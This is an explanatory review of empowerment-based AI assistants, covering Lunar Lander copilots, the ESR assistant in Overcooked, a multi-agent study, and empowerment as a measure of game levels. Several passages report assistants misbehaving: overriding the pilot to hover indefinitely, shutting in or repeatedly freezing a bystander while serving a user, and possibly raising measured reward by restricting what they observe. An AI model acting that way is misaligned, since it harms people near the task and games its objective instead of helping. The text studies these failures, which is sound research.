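4. From the commands that remain, it carries out the one most like the pilot's.

Suppose the worst command has a value of 0, the best has 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the value Reddy and colleagues used with human players. The cut-off is then 4. If the pilot pushes left with the main engine off, and this command has a value of 3, the copilot will not carry it out. If only the three commands with the main engine on are above the cut-off, the copilot pushes left and fires the main engine, so the pilot still decides the direction. The copilot would fly alone at $\alpha = 0$ and never interfere at $\alpha = 1$.

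### Ten random flights in place of a channel capacity

The copilot's training needs a value for empowerment at every step, while a person is playing. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is too slow for this and needs a table of discrete states. Counting distinct outcomes doesn't work either, because position in this game is continuous. Ten simulated flights would almost always end in ten slightly different places, so nearly every situation would have the same count.

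Du and colleagues measured how far apart the outcomes are. From the current state, the program simulates ten flights with random commands and computes the variance of the final positions. A large variance means different commands would take the craft to very different places.

This can be a fair substitute for channel capacity if chance affects every state equally. In the simplest textbook case, with one dimension and bell-shaped distributions, the information that actions carry into outcomes is

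$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{V}{W},$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the outcomes and $W$ is the part due to chance. If $W$ is the same everywhere, the state with the larger spread also has more empowerment. If $W$ varies, the ranking can be wrong. A state with $V = 4$ and $W = 1$ has 1 bit, while one with $V = 9$ and $W = 9$ has none, but the second has the larger spread.

A reviewer of *AvE* (2020) gave a more vivid example in the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper. A wheelchair that maximised this spread might prefer to cross the road through moving traffic, where many outcomes are possible, rather than at a pedestrian crossing, where the occupant almost certainly reaches the other side. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes uniform and fairly weak noise.

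The estimate can also be wrong when there is no noise. Two equally likely outcomes ten metres apart have a variance of 25, while eleven equally likely outcomes spaced evenly over the same ten metres have a variance of 10. The usual method, which counts distinct outcomes, gives 1 bit for the first case and 3.46 bits for the second.

Du and colleagues checked the estimate on a simulated pendulum, whose true pattern of empowerment is known. The estimate had the right general shape, peaking where the pendulum stands upright and falling where it lacks the energy to swing all the way round. This is somewhat reassuring, but one reviewer still thought it a stretch to call the method an application of empowerment.

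### The reward for landing

The estimate enters the copilot's training as a bonus:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

The first term is the copilot's reward without the bonus, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the bonus. The formula has no term for the copilot's own empowerment or for transfer empowerment. The bonus measures what the craft could do regardless of who is flying it, because the ten simulated flights use random commands for a craft that the human and copilot both control.

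In Lunar Lander, $R_{\text{original}}$ rewarded the copilot for landing at the flags. The copilot couldn't see them, but this reward let it learn to infer the pilot's destination from recent commands. The reward in Reddy and colleagues' system also penalised speed, tilt, crashes and leaving the screen. Du and colleagues built on that system but don't list every term they kept. If they kept the penalties for speed and tilt, the reward already encouraged both of their copilots to fly steadily.

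The landing reward was necessary. When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Suppose a landing earns 100 points, and each step of delay reduces the value of any reward by 1 per cent. Hovering for a very long time is then worth about 100 times the bonus for one step, so hovering is better than landing at once if the weighted bonus is more than 1 point per step. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001.

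One of the NeurIPS reviewers argued that this combined help that has a goal with help that doesn't, which seems right. The study shows that empowerment can improve a copilot that is learning a task, a more modest result than showing that a copilot can help without being given a task.

### Four faulty pilots

Du and colleagues first used simulated pilots. They trained a program that could see the flags and landed 58.2 per cent of the time, then impaired it in different ways. Each copilot had 500 attempts to learn. The table shows the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot of each kind, averaged over ten repetitions of 100 attempts.

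| Pilot's fault | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus made no real difference to the slow pilot. It helped most with the error-prone one, which did worse with the ordinary copilot than alone. Reddy and colleagues had reported 24 per cent for a similar pilot with their copilot, so the ordinary copilot here may have been unusually poor. But the two experiments differed in training and testing, so the discrepancy is only a reason to be cautious about the size of the gain.

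### Twenty human pilots

The participants were 11 men and 9 women aged 21 to 49. Each practised for 25 attempts and then made 50 attempts with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. Du and colleagues balanced the order of the copilots so that practice wouldn't favour either one. Both copilots had trained for 500 attempts with the slow simulated pilot and kept learning as people played.

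With the bonus, participants landed about 16 or 17 times in 50 attempts, compared with 8 or 9 without it (p < 0.0001). According to Du and colleagues, the ordinary copilot sometimes let the craft build up too much speed, and sometimes took over and flew away from the flags. The copilot with the bonus slowed the craft down and steadied it, which gave people time to steer.

Du and colleagues don't report crash rates, so some of the failed attempts may have ended in endless hovering instead of a crash. They also didn't test people without a copilot, so we don't know how much their better copilot improved on flying alone. It probably helped, because the 12 people in Reddy and colleagues' study landed more often and crashed less with a copilot than without one.

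Participants also answered a questionnaire on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last column gives the p-value after correcting for asking seven questions.

| Statement | With bonus | Without bonus | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |
| Its assistance increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.21 |
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
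| It often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |
| It gave too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.84 |
| It did not give enough assistance | 3.0 | 3.45 | 0.98 |
| Its quality improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.672 |

Only the first difference is significant after the correction. The others, including the one for control, all favour the bonus, so a larger study might well confirm them. Still, empowerment is supposed to measure control, and the evidence that people felt more in control is much weaker than the evidence that they landed more often. Several participants noticed that the craft became steadier but responded less to the left and right thrusters.

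When participants compared the two copilots, the most common answer was the strongest possible preference for the one with the bonus. But the mean was only 4.9, with a standard deviation of 2, so some participants must have preferred the other. They were not asked whether the bonus made the game more fun.

A reviewer doubted that a copilot could learn anything from its human partner in 50 attempts. People agreed that both copilots improved over time, but they may have been noticing their own improvement rather than the copilots'. A comparison with a copilot that stopped learning after its 500 practice attempts would have shown whether the copilots were learning from their partners.

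### When guessing the goal works better

The usual alternative to empowerment is goal inference, in which an assistant watches what a person does, estimates their goal, and helps them reach it. Du and colleagues compared the two in a small grid world with a simulated person. Heavy blocks trap the person in a corner or the centre of the grid, and the assistant can move a block to any free neighbouring cell. An attempt fails if the person hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

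The empowerment assistant simulated 1,000 random continuations and counted the different arrangements of person and blocks they led to. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
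| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers it with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Maximises the spread of outcomes | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

Goal inference is clearly better when the list of goals is short and contains the right one. It never fails, and in the centre it needs little more than half as many steps as empowerment. Reddy and colleagues found something similar in Lunar Lander. A copilot that knew the possible landing sites and roughly how the pilot behaved, and explicitly inferred the intended site, helped the slow simulated pilot more than a copilot that received only raw commands.

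When its list of possible goals is long or wrong, the assistant sometimes puts a block on the real goal. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no new information, so neither of them moves again. An empowerment assistant would clear the block because that gives the person another cell to enter. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by switching to empowerment in cases like this.

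The comparison slightly favors empowerment. A real person would probably signal that the block was in the way, and a better inference program could learn from its partner stopping. When someone is trapped, almost any increase in their options helps. Du and colleagues also didn't compare the two methods using human players, so the doubled landing rate isn't evidence that empowerment works better than goal inference.

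### Why steadiness pays in this game

A craft that is high, slow and upright can still reach many landing sites, while one that is tumbling towards the ground can reach hardly any, because most commands lead to the same crash. Steadying the craft therefore preserves the pilot's options, and it is also what an unskilled pilot most needs help with. The premise that more options help a player holds unusually well here, at least until the last few metres. Touching down gives up nearly all the craft's options, so the landing reward has to motivate that final step.

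Other ways of encouraging steadiness might work just as well. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) trained a copilot to avoid crashing or leaving the screen, and lightly rewarded it for flying slowly and upright. The reward had no empowerment term and did not depend on reaching the flags. The copilot adds a correction to the pilot's command, and training keeps this correction as small as possible while the craft stays safe. With its help, sixteen people landed about 90 per cent of the time. It also helped them fly to targets in mid-air, a task it had never trained for.

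Schaff and Walter's 90 per cent isn't comparable with Du and colleagues' 33 per cent because Schaff and Walter used continuously adjustable thrusters and trained their copilot for 100 million steps, at least 180 times as many as Du and colleagues' copilots could have had. But their result does show that a copilot can do without the landing reward if a designer writes down what safe flying means. The advantage of Du and colleagues' approach is that steadiness emerges without such a description. Measuring this advantage would require training two otherwise identical copilots, one with the empowerment bonus and one with a simple bonus for slow, level flight.

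The same reasoning would fail for a pilot who wants to take a risk. Suppose a skilled player lets the craft fall and plans to brake at the last moment, which requires firing the main engine for eight steps in a row. Half of the six commands fire it, so a random flight does this once in 256 tries on average, and the chance that any of the ten simulated flights does it is about 4 per cent. The estimate would therefore treat the fall as a near-certain crash, although the player has it under control. A copilot with a large enough bonus would brake early and spoil the manoeuvre.

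Exact empowerment would account for the late braking, since it is calculated using the best distribution over actions rather than a random one. It would still be low when the player deliberately commits to a course, such as flying into a narrow canyon to land at the bottom. A copilot could allow for this by giving the player more control as their landings improve, but its behavior would then depend on the player's skill and goals as well as their options.

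The NeurIPS verdict on the paper cites the simple test environments as a limitation, and later work has done little to address it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an empowerment-based copilot in shared control with people. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (2025) uses human empowerment to judge how considerately a robot moves among pedestrians, but only in simulations. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) had 12 people steer a cursor under five kinds of control. These included Reddy and colleagues' method and a condition with no assistance, but none used empowerment.

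*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a study in which 24 people picked up objects with a robot arm that gave them varying amounts of help towards a goal. They felt less in control when the arm acted more autonomously. An empowerment-based copilot might avoid this loss by leaving the choice of goal to the person. In the questionnaire, Du and colleagues' participants reported somewhat more control with the bonus, but they were comparing it with another copilot, not with flying alone.

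## Learned partners in Overcooked and in worlds with several people

The assistants described so far estimate empowerment by simulating what could happen next, which requires a model of the game and quickly becomes slow or inaccurate. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant that learns from experience how much its partner's actions affect what happens. It raised the scores of simulated partners in the cooking game Overcooked without being rewarded for cooking. In a 2025 study of worlds with two simulated people, similar assistants often helped one person by shutting the other in.

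### Learning how much a partner's action mattered

Myers and colleagues call their method Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It rewards the assistant when knowing the partner's action $a^H$ makes a later state $s^+$ easier to predict from the current state $s$:

$$r = \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the partner is at a fork, turns left or right equally often, and reaches the intended room nine times in ten. The probability that the partner ends up in the left room is 0.5 before the turn and 0.9 after a left turn. If the partner then arrives there, the assistant's reward is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. If the partner ends up in the wrong room, the reward is −2.32 bits. The average reward is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the turn and the room. If a box blocks the left path, both turns lead to the same room and the reward is zero,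 so the assistant has a reason to move the box.

The assistant doesn't know these probabilities, so it learns to estimate their ratio:

1. It plays with its partner and stores what happens.
2. One neural network, $\phi$, turns the state, the assistant's action and the partner's action into a list of numbers. A second, $\phi'$, does the same without the partner's action, and a third, $\psi$, describes a later state.
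3. Training sets the networks a matching exercise. For each stored moment, they must pick out the later state that really followed it from a batch of later states that followed other moments.
4. The better two lists match, the higher their product. After enough training, the difference $(\phi - \phi')^\top \psi(s^+)$ equals the reward above, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which actions are best.
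5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to earn more of this reward over time, and the cycle starts again.

ESR samples the later state from a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, so it avoids the dungeon companion's short lookahead and random player model. When Myers and colleagues made the assistant greedy, choosing the most empowering action at each step without planning for future reward, it performed far worse in their grid world. The companion's formula is greedy in the same way.

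### A measure that depends on how the partner plays

ESR measures influence under the partner's actual behaviour, whereas empowerment usually assumes the best case. Myers and colleagues call this *effective empowerment*. Recorded play is enough to estimate it, and it excludes options the partner never uses. In the earlier example of the locked exits and the furniture, the 64 ways of arranging the furniture would add nothing to the effective empowerment of a player who ignored it.

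A predictable partner has little effective empowerment, because the information an action carries can't exceed the uncertainty about the action. A player who always turns left at a fork therefore scores zero there, whether or not the right-hand path is open. An assistant could get more reward by steering a skilled player into situations where their next move is hard to guess. The formula implies this, but the experiments didn't test for it.

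*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this property in a writing assistant. The assistant learns to supply text that the person would have had little empowerment in writing, which in practice means text that another language model can easily predict. The person still makes the less predictable choices. A game companion could similarly take over routine chores, though the writing assistant accounts for only the immediate effect of the person's next action.

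### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and reward, which they believe is the first of its kind. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be effective empowerment added up over time, in natural-logarithm units, and $J$ the partner's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$J \geq \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $\beta$ is higher for partners who choose the better action more reliably. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.25, a partner with $\beta = 5$ has an average reward of at least 0.27, and one with $\beta = 10$ at least 0.14. For the same empowerment, the guarantee is weaker for a better player.

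The proof needs a sufficiently long horizon and makes three assumptions about the partner and the world:

- The partner's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so no state is more likely to matter than another.
- Every state remains reachable, given enough time.
- The partner chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their expected reward.

Many games violate the first two of the theorem's assumptions. Most arrangements of onions and plates are useless to a cook, and a dead character or a box stuck in a corner makes some states permanently unreachable. The result is also an average over all the goals the partner might have, so we can conclude little from it about a player with one particular goal. It gives only a minimum for the partner's reward, so an assistant could raise empowerment while the actual reward fell, as long as the reward stayed above that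 minimum. The theorem explains why empowerment might be a sensible objective, but the experiments are better evidence that it helps.

### Blocks and soup

The first experiment used the block-moving grid from *AvE*, with more blocks in the harder versions. With 2 blocks, ESR eventually did as well as *AvE*'s method but took longer to learn. With 5, 7 and 10 blocks, ESR earned significantly more reward, while *AvE*'s method did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

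Overcooked is a more demanding test. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the research version as a two-player soup-making game in which both players can see everything, so the difficulty comes from coordinating with the other cook. Myers and colleagues paired their assistant with a program trained to imitate a human player. The scores below are for three kitchens. The reward inference assistant estimated its partner's goal from the partner's behaviour and then pursued that goal.

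| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | *AvE*'s method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR scored between 21 and 40 per cent more than the random assistant, even though its reward included nothing about soup. The lunar lander study, by contrast, included a reward for landing. The Aalto thesis also tested help without a task reward, but its supportive character did not outperform a random one.

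However, the two rival assistants were weak. Neither clearly beat the random assistant in any kitchen, and both did much worse than it in Cramped Room. All the assistants scored very low in Coordination Ring, and Myers and colleagues averaged only five training runs there. They also didn't include an assistant trained directly on the score, which would have shown how much a team's score drops when the assistant doesn't know the task.

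One episode in Coordination Ring shows how this assistant differs from one that pursues the score. Two pots were available, one nearly full and the other empty. The assistant waited until its partner put an onion in the empty pot, then added another there. Filling the nearly full pot would presumably have produced soup sooner, but following the partner gave the partner's choice more influence on the outcome.

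Myers and colleagues tested only simulated partners and acknowledge that real people may behave differently. They also note that the assistant must observe its partner's actions. This is easy in a video game because the software receives every button press. Another limitation they list is that the assistant learns by trial and error. A studio would therefore have to train it before release rather than let it practise on customers. They also warn that an assistant that could restrict what it observes might raise its measured reward without helping anyone.

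No study from 2026 appears to have tested an empowerment-based partner with human Overcooked players, although researchers now have good ways to do so. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played with six kinds of AI partner and rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way". *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes a web version of the game that records collisions and asks players how well they and the AI worked as a team. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) counts how many dishes the person and the AI each deliver, and found that their shares could change while the total stayed the same. This count would suit ESR because an assistant that follows its partner's lead should leave more of the important work to the partner, which a team score can't show.

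### When a second person is in the way

Myers and colleagues assumed there was only one person to help and warned that developers must consider whose empowerment they maximise. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*) tested what happens when an assistant serves a user while another person, the bystander, is nearby.

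They define disempowerment by comparison. Let $J_B^E(\pi)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode in which the assistant follows policy $\pi$, with later steps counting slightly less. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

$$J_B^E(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B^E(\pi_A) > 0,$$

where $\pi_A$ is what the assistant has learned and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, such as acting at random. The assistant doesn't have to intend any harm, and the bystander doesn't have to miss a goal.

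The program estimates the values by trying each action a person could take, then moving everyone at random and recording where that person ends up. The estimate therefore reflects the layout the assistant has created but not what the assistant will do next, although the definition refers to the assistant's actual policy.

The user and the bystander are programs that head for their own goals on a grid. Each earns a point for reaching a goal, and neither's points reduce the other's. The assistant knows neither goal. Yang and colleagues first tried four kinds of assistant, each in one hand-designed layout with a narrow hallway and a user who started trapped in a corner.

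| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | Pushed a box across the hallway and shut the bystander in |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull | Helped the user less, but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box from a distance | Disempowered the bystander without being able to block anyone with its own body |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | Learned to freeze the bystander more and more often |

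The bystander lost empowerment in all four layouts, whether the assistant maximised the user's empowerment or a simpler measure of the user's choices. In the first layout, the user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside instead of pushing the box. But the assistant's objective didn't include the bystander, so it wasn't rewarded for pulling the box back.

Freezing came from the same objective, though it looks more hostile. The user's empowerment rose with the use of freezing, perhaps because a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way or make the outcome of the user's actions less certain.

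Yang and colleagues then tried 110 combinations of key and goal positions in the first world. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it stopped the assistant from pushing the box across. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on the two people wanting the same thing, but all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions.

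A revised version of the study also used randomly generated layouts. Between 27 and 96 per cent of these layouts led to disempowerment, depending on what the assistant could do and what it maximised. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The generator still placed boxes around the user and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user had a lot to gain and the bystander had a lot to lose. The percentages therefore don't show how often disempowerment would happen in ordinary game levels.

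The revised version also gives a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. The theorem concerns actions that raise the user's long-term empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with the reference. If the assistant takes such actions often enough that the bystander's total loss exceeds any gains from the assistant's other actions, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. This conclusion nearly restates the condition, and the theorem doesn't predict which layouts will produce such actions. Bottlenecks that the assistant can open or close are the most obvious candidates.

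### A crossing with one box

The mechanism can be seen in a layout small enough to count by hand. Four dead-end passages, each two cells long, meet at a crossing, for a total of nine cells. The user is at the end of the south passage and the bystander at the end of the west passage. A box next to the user blocks the way out. The assistant has no body and can move the box one cell at a time.

The two people can step in four directions or stay still, but they can't push the box or pass through each other. The lookahead is four steps, which is enough to reach any cell that isn't blocked. Each calculation treats the other person as stationary.

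| Final position of the box | Moves needed | Cells the user can reach | Cells the bystander can reach | Sum of both (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South passage, as at the start | 0 | 1 (0 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) | 2.81 |
| West passage, next to the crossing | 2 | 7 (2.81 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | 2.81 |
| North passage, next to the crossing | 2 | 6 (2.58 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) | 5.17 |
| End of the north passage | 3 | 7 (2.81 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) | 5.61 |

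An assistant that considers only the user moves the box into the west passage, because this gives the user seven cells in two moves. Doing so also traps the bystander. Moving the box to the end of the north passage would leave both people with seven cells, but it takes an extra move and gives the user no more cells.

### Counting the bystander's options too

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues call joint empowerment. In the crossing, this assistant would move the box to the end of the north passage, and nobody would be worse off. If it had time for only two moves, it would move the box to the near end of the north or east passage.

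That second choice closes one whole passage, although it only reduces the number of cells the user can reach from seven to six, a loss of 0.22 bits. The assistant doesn't know the user's goal, and north and east have the same score, so it may as well choose between them at random. If the goal is in one of those passages, the user's chance of reaching it falls from certainty to one in two.

Joint empowerment largely solved the problem, although Yang and colleagues had expected it not to. They tested it on the 106 versions in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. They report that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the other 48 per cent. The two percentages seem to be swapped, because the appendix to the paper's first version counts 51 cases with a rise and 55 without a significant change. Where the bystander's empowerment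 rose, it ended 2.08 per cent above its level with a random assistant. In the other cases, it ended 0.59 per cent below, which was not a significant difference.

Across the 106 versions, the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only the user, while the bystander earned significantly more. The user's empowerment also rose less. In one version that the study examines more closely, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

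This result is more qualified than the one in a one-page conference abstract from the same year, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). The abstract announces extensions of empowerment that help one person "without harming another". Joint empowerment comes close to avoiding harm to the bystander, but only by giving the user less help.

Adding up players' empowerment may also be a poor way to share options between them. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying the numbers of reachable states, so an outcome in which one player can reach 17 cells and the other only 1 scores higher than one in which both can reach 4. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises earlier work on empowerment for not dealing with several people. It proposes an objective that combines people's empowerment using methods from social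 choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's interests into one decision. The objective also takes into account whether people can reach goals, which in the crossing would help to distinguish losing access to a cell from losing access to an exit.

### Companions for more than one player

A companion in a multiplayer game could easily cause the same trouble. If it serves only its owner, it might clear the owner's path by pushing rubble into a doorway that a teammate needs. A companion with a stun attack might use it on a teammate, as the fourth assistant used freezing. The teammate would probably see this as sabotage, although the companion had no goal involving them. In a competitive game, though, reducing an opponent's options is part of playing well.

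With coupled empowerment maximisation, a designer could give each teammate a positive weight smaller than that of the companion's owner. If the user's weight is 1, any weight above about 0.09 for the bystander would keep the box out of the west passage in the two-move version of the crossing. Yang and colleagues tested only equal weights, so we don't know whether a small weight would protect bystanders in their worlds with less harm to the user.

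They also warn that joint empowerment would be hard to use with several bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them can do. This should be less of a problem in a game, where the software already lists every character's abilities. Computing empowerment for a full team by exhaustive search would still be slow, and learned estimates like ESR's would have to cope with teammates who play differently and who leave or join mid-match.

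## Predicting how a level feels before anyone plays it

Empowerment can also be used to assess levels in games that have no companion or adversary. In 2017, Guckelsberger and colleagues used it to estimate how levels of a running game would feel. Eight people then played levels with low and high average empowerment. They found the low-empowerment levels harder and more absorbing, and most preferred them. This is a problem for companions designed to raise the player's empowerment, because players may prefer levels where they have less of it.

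### Too many levels to test on people

Researchers usually study player experience by questioning people or recording them as they play. This works for a few versions of a game, but a generator can produce thousands of levels, some of them during play, and nobody can test them all on people first. Spelunky's level generator avoids the problem by arranging rooms designed in advance. This gives the game's designers some control over the experience but limits what the generator can produce.

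Researchers had found two shortcuts. They could collect players' ratings once and train a program to predict the ratings of new levels, or a designer could write a formula, such as one that estimates a level's challenge from how wide its gaps are, how far the character can jump and whether there are enemies. Both can go out of date when the game changes. If a designer adds a power-up to a battle in the shooter Doom, the battle will feel very different, but the predictions will stay the same until somebody collects new ratings or rewrites the formula.

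Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither ratings nor a designer's knowledge of what each object in the game means. It has three steps:

1. An artificial player plays the level, and the program records the states it passes through. This leaves out states that the rules allow but that no player would reach.
2. The program computes the player's empowerment in each recorded state.
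3. It averages these values, and the average is the prediction for the level.

The artificial player doesn't try to maximise empowerment. It only has to go where people would go, which is easy in a game with one route and much harder in an open world.

### A game with one button

For the test, Guckelsberger and colleagues made RoboRunner, in which a robot drives through a space station from left to right at a constant speed. The player has one button, which makes the robot jump if it is on the ground. The level has chasms that the robot must jump over, and nothing in it happens by chance.

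The program uses *state-expected empowerment*, the average empowerment of the states that the player may be in after the next move:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^n]_{s_t} = \sum_{a_t} p(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{s_{t+1}} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \mathfrak{E}^n_{s_{t+1}}.$$

Here $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the player chooses action $a_t$, and $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that this action leads to state $s_{t+1}$. The formula weights the empowerment of each possible next state by how likely the player is to reach it.

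The study used a lookahead of one step. In each step the player either presses the button or doesn't, which leads to at most two different outcomes. The game is deterministic, so empowerment is at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. It is zero when the button has no effect, for example after the robot has fallen. A level's score is an average of these values, so it can't exceed 1 bit either.

As a simplified example of what the score measures, suppose the player is equally likely to press the button or not, solid ground is always worth 1 bit, and a chasm is worth 0 bits. A jump counts as one action that ends where the robot lands.

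| Robot's position | If it drives on | If it jumps | State-expected empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a long platform | Ground | Ground | 1 bit |
| Edge of a chasm it can clear | Chasm | Ground | 0.5 bits |
| On a platform, one jump away from a chasm | Ground | Chasm | 0.5 bits |
| Edge of a chasm it can't clear | Chasm | Chasm | 0 bits |

One level in the study fits this pattern. The score is lower on a tiny platform at position 47, because the robot can get back onto solid ground only by jumping. The score is higher at position 42, because a jump from there lands on the platform.

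If every position in a level offers at least one safe choice, average empowerment of 0.65 bits means that one of the two choices is fatal at 70 per cent of positions, compared with 30 per cent at an average of 0.85 bits. In this game, then, average empowerment roughly measures how often a mistake would kill the robot.

### Making the levels and testing them

A genetic algorithm produced the levels. It started with a population of candidate levels, kept those whose mean state-expected empowerment was closest to a target value, and changed and recombined them over many rounds. The artificial player checked that each level was playable and found the positions a person could reach. To imitate human reaction time, the researchers didn't let it jump from the block it had just landed on.

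Levels that scored below 0.65 bits had such short platforms and large gaps that they were almost unplayable. Those above 0.95 had hardly any gaps and no longer resembled a typical running game. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore chose 0.65 for the low setting, 0.85 for the high setting and 0.75 for a tutorial. They used two levels at each setting, in case the score didn't reflect some local peculiarity of a level.

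Eight people took part, five men and three women. Most came from the university's master's and doctoral programmes in games, and they played about 16 hours a month on average. The researchers wanted experienced players because someone who couldn't get far in the levels could say little about them.

Each participant learned the controls in a tutorial level and then played one low and one high level while thinking aloud. They stopped playing a level once they had completed it or tried five times. The researchers varied the order of the levels and afterwards asked participants whether they had noticed any differences, whether the levels had felt different and which they had enjoyed more.

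They then analysed the transcripts by theme, labelling what people said, grouping the labels and looking for groups that recurred across participants. The method shows what kinds of experience the levels produced but isn't designed to measure how common each kind is or what caused it.

### Most participants preferred less empowerment

Participants consistently found the low levels more challenging. The challenge was partly physical, because they had to react quickly to jump off a short platform before the robot drove over its edge, and partly cognitive, because they had to judge distances and plan where to land. One participant explained that jumping as early as possible could leave the robot where its next jump would end in a hole.

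Almost everyone felt more passive in the high levels, where one player "kind of waited" on the long platforms. More than half had to concentrate harder in the low levels, and some described the experience as flow, complete absorption in a task. Most wanted to try again after failing. Participants also talked about remembering their mistakes and about their progress between attempts.

The low levels weren't always pleasant. People were happy when they succeeded, but repeated falls at the same spot made some of them angry, tense or anxious. One player said one small platform gave them "the heebie-jeebies". Most still preferred the low levels, usually because they were more involving.

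Two of the printed quotations are probably mislabeled. One describes smaller and less frequent gaps, and the other describes longer stretches without jumping. The paper assigns both to the low condition, but the surrounding text uses them as evidence that the high levels were easier and more passive. If the labels are correct, two participants experienced the levels the other way round, which would matter in a group of eight.

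### A companion that fills in the gaps

If a companion in RoboRunner could fill in chasms and tried to maximize the player's average score, it would fill every one, because each filled chasm would turn some positions worth 0.5 bits into positions worth 1 bit. The level would then be flat, with a score of 1 bit and nothing for the player to do. Guckelsberger and colleagues had excluded levels much less flat than this because they were hardly running games any more. The same concern applies to the dungeon companion that shoots every enemy in sight.

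*What Can I Do for You* (2026) tested different kinds of help from an AI companion with 24 people playing virtual reality games. Players' workload was lowest when the companion carried out tasks by itself and didn't interact with them, but they also felt much less in control of events and had a worse experience. An empowerment-based companion would add to the player's options instead of doing the player's work, so the harm isn't quite the same, but in both cases making the game easier can make it worse.

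A designer could set the companion to keep the player's empowerment near a chosen value instead of maximising it. In RoboRunner, a target of 0.65 would make the companion fill in a chasm when the level was too hard and leave other chasms alone. But the right value would probably differ between games and players, so the designer would have to find it by playtesting.

### Having an effect, being in control and facing a challenge

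Guckelsberger and colleagues distinguish three experiences that are easy to confuse, rather than concluding that players dislike empowerment. Effectance is the feeling of having an effect, which a player gets from immediate feedback and from influencing the game world. Control includes effectance but also requires that the player can bring about what they want. Challenge depends on how hard the game is relative to the player's abilities.

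They think that empowerment relates most directly to effectance, uncertainty of outcomes and the feeling of control. Changing the level would then affect challenge, concentration and emotion indirectly. One participant in the study jumped repeatedly on a long platform just for fun, apparently enjoying effectance without any challenge.

If this is right, a companion could increase effectance without removing the challenge. Suppose RoboRunner had a second button that sounded a horn, and the player's sensors registered the sound. On the ground, the player could then drive on silently, jump or sound the horn. These three outcomes would give 1.58 bits of empowerment instead of 1, and the chasms would be as hard to cross as before.

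The experiment can't show whether people would have enjoyed such a level more, because all its levels had the same button and the same kind of feedback, and lower empowerment always came with harder jumps. The distinction is a plausible but untested interpretation of the results.

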